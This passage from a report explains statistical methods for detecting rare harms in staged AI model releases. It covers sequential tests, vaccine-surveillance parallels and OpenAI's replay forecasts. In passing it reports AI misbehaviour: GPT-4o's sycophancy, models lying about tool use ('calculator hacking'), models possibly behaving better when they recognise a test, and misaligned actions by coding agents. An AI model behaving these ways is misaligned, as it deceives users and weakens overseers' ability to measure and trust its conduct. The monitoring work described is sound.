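Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm goes off after about 53 events on average. The table shows when each method reaches that number, assuming that 10,000 people enter each group per day, the base rate is 1 event per 100,000 user-days, and people keep upgrading at the same pace. The last column shows the number of harm events that the old version would not have caused.

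| Method | Typical day of alarm | Extra harm events by then |
|---|---|---|
| Open window | 18 | 18 |
| Cumulative windowed analysis | 28 | 41 |
| Bounded window | 32 | 53 |

If the company stops on day 14, the chance that the sequential test has detected the doubling is about 34 percent with an open window and 6 percent with a bounded one. A single exact test on that day has a 53 percent chance of detecting it with an open window and a 27 percent chance with a bounded one.

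The bounded window does even worse if no new users join after day 14. The open window keeps gaining events from existing users and typically reaches 53 events on day 19. The bounded window stops gaining events on day 21, when it has about 29, and would miss the doubling about 70 percent of the time.

### When the baseline or the rollout share changes

Let λ(t) be the baseline rate, which may vary over time, ρ the treatment group's share of user-days, and r the ratio of the new version's harm rate to the old one's. The chance that the next event comes from the treatment group is:

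ρrλ(t) / [ρrλ(t) + (1 − ρ)λ(t)] = ρr / (ρr + 1 − ρ)

The baseline appears in every term, so it cancels. Lindon and Malek show why this matters with a comparison of two sign-up pages at a streaming company. An analysis that assumed constant sign-up rates gave contradictory results, so the rates must have been changing. When the researchers assumed only that the ratio between the two pages' rates was constant, they could pick the better page in about one week instead of nine. In another test, a bug stopped videos from starting on about 60 percent of devices, and their method detected it in less than a second.

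If the new version is worse only at weekends, r is not constant, so the formula no longer estimates the ratio accurately. The false alarm limit still holds, because it depends only on what happens when the versions are equally harmful.

A small first stage takes longer to reveal a harm but hurts fewer people before the harm is detected. Suppose the new version gets 10 percent of user-days. It would produce 10 percent of harm events if the two versions were equally harmful, and 0.2/1.1, or 18 percent, if its rate were doubled. Each new-version event therefore multiplies the evidence by 1.82, and each old-version event multiplies it by 0.91. With the same total number of entrants, an open window typically raises an alarm on day 29, compared with day 18 under an equal split, but by then the new version has caused only about 9 extra harm events instead of 18.

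When a company widens a rollout, the analyst has to use the new version's share of usage at the time of each event. Suppose two versions are equally harmful, and the new one accounts for 10 percent of 10 million user-days in the first week and 50 percent of 10 million in the second. If the harm rate for both versions rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 user-days between the weeks, the new version has 160 events in 6 million user-days and the old one has 240 in 14 million. The new version's pooled rate is 56 percent higher only because a larger share of its use came in the second week, when the harm rate was higher.

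Repeated harm to the same person also makes the game unfair. If every incident produces three events, the evidence grows by a third per incident on average, even when the versions are equally harmful. Counting only each user's first harm event prevents this.

Counting only each user's first harm event also removes one reason for using bounded windows in sequential tests, because a first event doesn't change once it's confirmed. Atlassian waits until each user's result is final before including it. Otherwise, a user's total would keep changing after the analyst had tested it.

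*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that most sequential methods for drug safety assume that data already tested will not change. Reviewers of AI harms should therefore make a final decision on each case before it enters the test. They should also review cases from both groups in the order they occurred. If they read the new version's flagged conversations first, its events will enter the test early and could trigger a false alarm.

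### Tests that don't assume a doubling

The likelihood-ratio test works best for the size of increase it was designed to detect. If it was designed to detect a doubling of harm but the new version raises harm by only half, the alarm takes nearly 290 events on average to sound. If the increase is less than about 41 percent, the evidence tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound.

Lindon and Malek avoid choosing one increase by averaging the evidence over many possible ones. In the simplest version, every possible share of events for the treatment group, from 0 to 100 percent, gets equal weight. With equal groups and n events in total, the formula is:

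Evidence = 2ⁿ × T! × C! / (n + 1)!

With 21 and 10 events, this gives 1.5, compared with 7.3 for the test aimed at a doubling. If events split exactly two to one, it takes about 90 events to reach 20. But this test will eventually detect any constant difference, even if the new version is safer. Lindon and Malek suggest giving more weight to small differences when the analyst expects them.

After an alarm, the company still has to estimate how large the problem is. In *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, Lindon and Kallus (2024) calculate ranges for the expected number of events in each group and for the difference between them. With 95 percent probability, the ranges contain the true values at every moment of the test, so an analyst can watch them continuously. In the long run, evidence accumulates as fast in their test as in Lindon and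 Malek's. When the rate doubles, it accumulates only about 2 percent faster than in a test that uses a normal approximation. But the approximation can also raise too many false alarms while counts are small, which is when a company monitoring rare harms would rely on it.

In one example, a code rewrite meant to speed up video on Android phones and tablets contained a bug that crashed playback, and customers began calling for help. The method detected the rise in calls almost immediately, and a large streaming company now uses it to monitor all its active A/B tests.

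These methods treat harm events as independent Poisson events. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) drop that assumption and rely only on random assignment. They estimate how many users would have suffered the event by today if everyone who has joined so far had received the new version, and how many if everyone had received the old one. A user who has had no event so far counts as zero, as in an open window.

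This method doesn't require late upgraders to resemble early ones. Lindon and Kallus reject survival methods such as the Kaplan–Meier estimator in this setting because those methods do require it, and an early user's second week may be no guide to a late user's. But their method measures only harm that has already happened, so it can't predict what late upgraders will experience next.

They also prove that the error in the estimated difference between groups can drift in a predictable direction, because delayed events arrive at different times in the two groups. They therefore calculate a range for each group, using half the error allowance for each, and combine the two. The combined range was correct throughout the test in 99 percent of 200 simulated random assignments, against a target of 95 percent. For the doubled rate in the running example, their formula needs about 100 events with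 well-chosen settings. The guarantee is only approximate when there are few events.

In the paper's real example, memory leaks crashed some devices within minutes and others after hours, and the method detected the increase in crashes almost immediately. The paper warns that which version is better can depend on how long one waits, since a change may make events happen sooner without making them more common in the end. For an experiment like that, it suggests monitoring continuously until every user has completed a fixed period, which combines the early warning of an open window with the final result of a bounded one.

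### Netflix's release checks

The framework by Lindon and colleagues uses sequential tests to decide whether a release goes ahead. In a *canary test*, Netflix gives the new software to a small random group and a copy of the old software to another. If the new version is worse, the test alerts the developers. If any difference is smaller than a tolerance they set, the test ends and the release can continue. Without that tolerance, a test of two identical versions could run forever.

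In one test, the new software made videos slower to start, and the framework detected the delay in about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts. The company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more. Both tests used a 1 percent false alarm limit.

Netflix gets these speeds because people start videos constantly. Rare AI harms would take days or weeks to produce enough events. The framework's method for counts is also a poor fit for rare harms, because it compares the waiting times between events and assumes that the distribution of those times stays constant. The Netflix team says long tests are likely to violate this assumption and suggests using Lindon and Malek's test instead.

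### How vaccine monitoring works

Vaccine researchers have used sequential tests for rare harms since 2005. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, describes how US researchers first used Abraham Wald's 1945 likelihood-ratio test. They had to choose a specific increase in risk to test for, and a wrong choice could delay a warning or miss the harm, so researchers developed the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT.

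At each check, MaxSPRT uses whichever increase fits the data best. For two equal groups with more events in the treatment group, the logarithm of the evidence is:

T × ln(2T/n) + C × ln(2C/n)

If the treatment group doesn't have more events, the value is zero. With 21 events in the treatment group and 10 in the comparison group, it is 1.99, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 7.4. Choosing the best fit after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so a threshold of 20 would be too low. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that researchers calculate the threshold before they start, from the number of planned checks and the amount of data they expect at each.

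The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that analyses health records, had two early successes. In 2005, doctors and patients reported more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after a new meningitis vaccine. The network's tests found no link, which supported continuing vaccination. The network also found more seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors then began giving the chickenpox vaccine separately.

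MaxSPRT has also detected known drug risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test on records from about eight million insured people. The method found the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as harmless comparisons.

Early monitoring has also produced false leads. For the shingles vaccine Shingrix, it showed five times the expected risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the increase did not last. Gandhi and colleagues note that early vaccine recipients tend to be at higher risk. A similar difference could mislead a company that compared early adopters of an AI model with the general public.

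Comparisons with the past are another source of error. Of the 18 vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 78 percent used historical rates for comparison. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, probably because data collection had improved. An AI company would face the same problem if it improved its grader between versions. Using a randomized control group over the same dates avoids this problem.

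Some vaccine researchers also ignore alarms based on only one or two cases. Kulldorff and Silva's *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* shows that requiring a minimum number of events can increase power and shorten the average wait for an alarm at the same false alarm rate. Very early alarms would have accounted for some of the allowed false alarms, so ruling them out lets the test use a lower threshold later.

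### Choosing the threshold and the window

A false alarm delays a useful release and takes up reviewers' time, while a late alarm lets more people come to harm. The table shows results from the test for a doubled rate at three thresholds, again counting extra harm events up to the typical day of the alarm.

| Threshold | False alarm limit | Open: day | Open: extra harm events | Bounded: day | Bounded: extra harm events |
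|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 13 | 9 | 21 | 22 |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 18 | 32 | 53 |
| 100 | 1% | 23 | 27 | 46 | 107 |

A bounded window with a 20 percent false alarm limit still allows more harm than an open window with a 5 percent limit.

Suppose one new version in ten doubles the harm rate and the others change nothing. With an open window, lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 prevents about 0.8 harm events per release on average and adds at most 0.135 false alarms. The lower threshold is worthwhile if the company would accept one false alarm to prevent six harm events. It surely should for dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm, because a false alarm may only mean pausing the rollout for a few days while people read two or three dozen conversations. A company could pause the rollout at 5 and withdraw the version at 20, although a pause alone doesn't protect people who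 already have the new version.

A sequential test on an open window is also weak at detecting harm confined to people's first week. In the running example, the evidence would typically peak at about 3 on day 17 and then fall. The company can guard against this by running the test on both an open window and a cumulative windowed analysis, with a threshold of 40 for each, which keeps the combined false alarm limit at 5 percent.

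| When the rate doubles | Open window alone, threshold 20 | Both methods, threshold 40 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every day after the upgrade | Day 18 | Day 20 |
| Only the first 7 days | Usually never | Day 34 |
| From the eighth day onward | Day 32 | Day 34 |

The delay is two days in most cases, and it protects the company against a harm it would otherwise probably miss. A bounded window adds nothing here, because the cumulative windowed analysis covers the same first week and starts sooner. This fits Spotify's advice to count from first exposure when looking for errors.

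### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's A/B test because users liked it. A sequential test of their ratings, preferences and usage would have produced the same favourable result sooner, still without detecting the sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had also warned that the model seemed slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". User ratings may also have caused part of the problem, because OpenAI had started using thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

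The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A 7-day bounded window on the public release would have been empty, as it would have been for the o4-mini update that OpenAI withdrew two months later.

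In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in a 2025 forum post, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Flattery may be pleasant for a few days but harmful over months, and a short test would not capture that change.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

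### How much time a staged release allows

The time available for detecting harm varies widely among releases in 2026. Most GitHub Copilot tests last up to two weeks, while OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 to ChatGPT's paying subscribers one day before everyone else.

At the running example's pace, even a doubled harm rate would produce only about 8 events in the first 7 days, fewer than the minimum of 11 that the likelihood-ratio test requires. To expect 53 events by day 7, the company would need about 63,000 entrants per group per day.

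A service as large as ChatGPT could do this much faster. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which means at least 71 million user-days a day. Suppose the company gives a harmful version to a random 1 percent of users and compares them with everyone else, again with a base rate of 1 harm event per 100,000 user-days. If reviewers could confirm every event immediately, an open window would typically reveal a doubled rate in a little over a day, after about 8 extra harm events.

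If the company instead gives the new version to 99 percent of users and keeps 1 percent on the old one, detection takes only slightly longer, but the new version causes about 970 extra harm events before the increase is detected. With a 7-day bounded window, even a release to 1 percent of users would cause about 50 extra harm events before the first result arrived.

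## What can replaying old conversations show before anyone upgrades?

Unlike a live test, replay can find harms before anybody uses the new model. The candidate model is given conversations that people have already had with the old version, and graders check its answers, which no user sees. OpenAI calls its method *deployment simulation* and first tried it as a release check on GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Because nobody upgrades, the analyst doesn't have to choose between an open and a bounded window, but replay also can't show anything that develops after an upgrade.

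### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest. The part that remains is the *prefix*.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
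3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grader's instructions and calculate the share of replies that it labels harmful. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model, and compare the result with the forecast.

If the grader labels 12 replies harmful out of 200,000, for example, the forecast is 6 per 100,000.

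The date a user would have upgraded doesn't affect a replay, because each prefix produces one reply either way. If both versions answer prefixes from the same period, the users, dates and topics are also the same for both. But sampling by message gives heavy users more weight, much as a pooled rate does. Someone who sends 50 messages a week is ten times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends 5.

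Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognize, which matters because a model might behave better when it recognizes one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones, and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

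Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories in 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the rest were kinds of deception, such as lying about tools.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set in early March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, both of which had favoured their method.

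When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, or 92 percent. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, was right in 7. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where no version failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the usual test in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts, and replay was right in all four. For large changes across all 20 categories, replay was right 84 percent of the time.

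The median error in the forecast rates was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in harmful responses per 100,000.

| Type of response | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5-fold |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
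| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6-fold |
| Support for extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7-fold |
| Encouraging harmful dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0-fold |

The forecast was too low in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content. The last two rows are the most worrying for anyone studying chatbots' effects on vulnerable people. In both, the forecast was slightly below the old version's actual rate, and the harm then increased. The 92 percent figure leaves out these two categories because the difficult prompts didn't cover them.

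Replay's average score was also no better than that of a simple forecast that every rate will stay the same. Replay came closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer in 8. That is useful for catching a large regression, although a company doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

The worst error, 21-fold, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any gap between the rate in these replays and the real rate must come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Changes in the conversations alone would have produced no error above about 2.5-fold.

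### Which days the comparison covered

Checking a forecast against real use requires another observation window, which for GPT-5.4 was days 7 to 21 after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the real conversations came from 12 to 26 March. The window covered the same dates for everyone, so a person who first tried GPT-5.4 on 20 March would have contributed conversations from their first week of use.

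The windows for the earlier versions started at launch. OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) on 11 December, and the data for that version start that day and cover 52 days. The windows for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 covered 28 and 97 days.

The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 therefore uses a window that includes launch week for the first model but not for the second. Suppose harm is twice as common in a model's first week as afterward, and the sampled conversations are spread evenly over the window. GPT-5.2's average would be 13 percent above its rate after the first week, and an equally harmful GPT-5.4 would appear about 12 percent safer. This difference is too small to explain the large changes in the table, but a company looking for a 10 or 20 percent change should use matching windows.

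The age of the prefixes also matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from 11 December to 31 January, a period that included the holidays, and the newest were almost six weeks old when the GPT-5.4 window opened. Williams and colleagues chose a long period for broad coverage, but later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations might have worked better.

### Replaying both versions

A company can reduce the effect of the simulation's errors by replaying the conversations with the old version as well. If the simulation misses a third of the harm from each version, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this approach to compare simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment.

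The GPT-5.4 data suggest that this helps. In the nine categories with published simulations of both versions, the median error was about 1.5-fold for the forecast rate and about 1.25-fold for the forecast change. The method still missed some increases. Sexual content involving minors rose by 70 percent in real use but by only 8 percent in the simulations.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content rose and harmful mental health responses fell, each by about 40 percent. Each comparison allowed up to a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and OpenAI didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. Across ten categories, that allows an average of one false alarm even if nothing has changed. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, because it had since changed the simulation.

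Giving both versions the same prefixes can make the comparison more precise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes doing this for programming tasks. Suppose the old version answers 20 of 200,000 prefixes harmfully and the new one answers 40 harmfully, including 15 of the same prefixes. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives the difference of 20 a standard error of about 7.7. But the 15 shared failures cancel out of the difference, leaving 5 prefixes that only the old version answered harmfully and 25 that only the new one did. The standard error is therefore √30, or about 5.5, which is the same gain in precision as doubling the sample.

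Replay is harder for coding agents, which edit files and send network requests. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original code and records of earlier tool use. In one comparison, a grader mistook simulated work for real work 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The simulation found seriously misaligned actions more often with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

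### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their anonymized chats be published.

Estimates from replaying WildChat conversations had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. The 1.5-fold figure above is a median, which large errors affect less. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly identified the safer of two versions 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This is good enough for a rough outside check, but too unreliable to decide a release.

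Sheahan and Carroll analysed a larger set of models and found that 95 percent of forecasts based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were far larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. A dataset like this contains little evidence about harms that arise in long, emotional conversations.

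### What replay leaves out

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37 percent chance of containing none.

The harm in the running example is rarer still, at 1 event per 100,000 user-days, or roughly 1 per 310,000 responses if each user sends about three messages a day. To detect a doubling with 80 percent power, the company would need nearly 6 million responses from each version, unless pairing reduced the number. The company could generate that many with more computing power, but people would still have to confirm the grader's flags.

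Discovering a new kind of harm also takes a large sample. The audit by Williams and colleagues needed about 20 expected cases to be confident of finding at least 10, allowing for up to ten new types. With 700,000 conversations, it could reliably find behaviour that occurred in about 3 per 100,000. Finding behaviour that occurred in 1 per 100,000 would take 2 million conversations.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem of fixed prefixes. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so a replay can't show whether the new model would lead more conversations to go wrong. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 comes in a conversation that has turned delusional, and both models respond badly 2 percent of the time in such conversations. In a replay, both will have a rate of 2 bad responses per 100,000. If the new model's earlier replies make delusional conversations twice as common, its rate in actual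 use will be 4 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. OpenAI separately runs stress tests with simulated users who react to the model's answers, because some problems may appear only in long exchanges.

Replay also can't detect harms that build over weeks. It measures the new model's first reply to someone whose habits, and any stored memories, formed while using the old model. If the new model gradually makes people more reliant on it, that change won't appear in the old conversations.

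### Using replay to plan a live test

A company planning a live test needs to know how often the old version causes harm. It should take that rate from real logs, which have no simulation error. Replay is more useful for choosing the size of increase to look for. If the new version multiplies the rate by r, an ordinary one-sided test with a 5 percent false alarm limit has 80 percent power when the expected number of control-group events is about:

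E = 6.2 × (r + 1) / (r − 1)²

This is 19 events for a doubling and 62 for a 50 percent increase.

The company should allow for error in the forecast. If replay predicts a doubling but is off by a factor of 1.25, the true ratio could be as low as 1.6. In the running example, detecting a ratio of 1.6 with an open window would take about 43,000 entrants per group per day, compared with 18,000 for a doubling. The lower ratio is also a sensible choice for the target that a sequential test needs.

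Replay helps only indirectly in choosing the length of the window. If the new version's replies are already worse in replay, the harm should be present from the first day, which favours an open window if the harm lasts. Sorting the prefixes by length can also show whether the extra harm appears only late in a conversation. If it appears only after 20 messages, someone who sends three a day would need about a week to reach that point, so a 7-day window would capture very little of it. A replay that finds no extra harm is no reason to shorten the live test, because the remaining risks are those replay can't detect.

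Replay is also useful after the live test. Suppose the control group has 10 harmful responses per 100,000 and the treatment group has 20. The company then runs the new model on the control group's conversations and gets 12. If the replay is accurate, 2 of the 10 extra harmful responses come from worse answers to the same conversations, and 8 from changes in the conversations themselves. The company could repeat the calculation for users' first and second weeks after the upgrade. If the number that comes from changed conversations grows, the harm is still increasing, and a bounded seven-day window will understate it.
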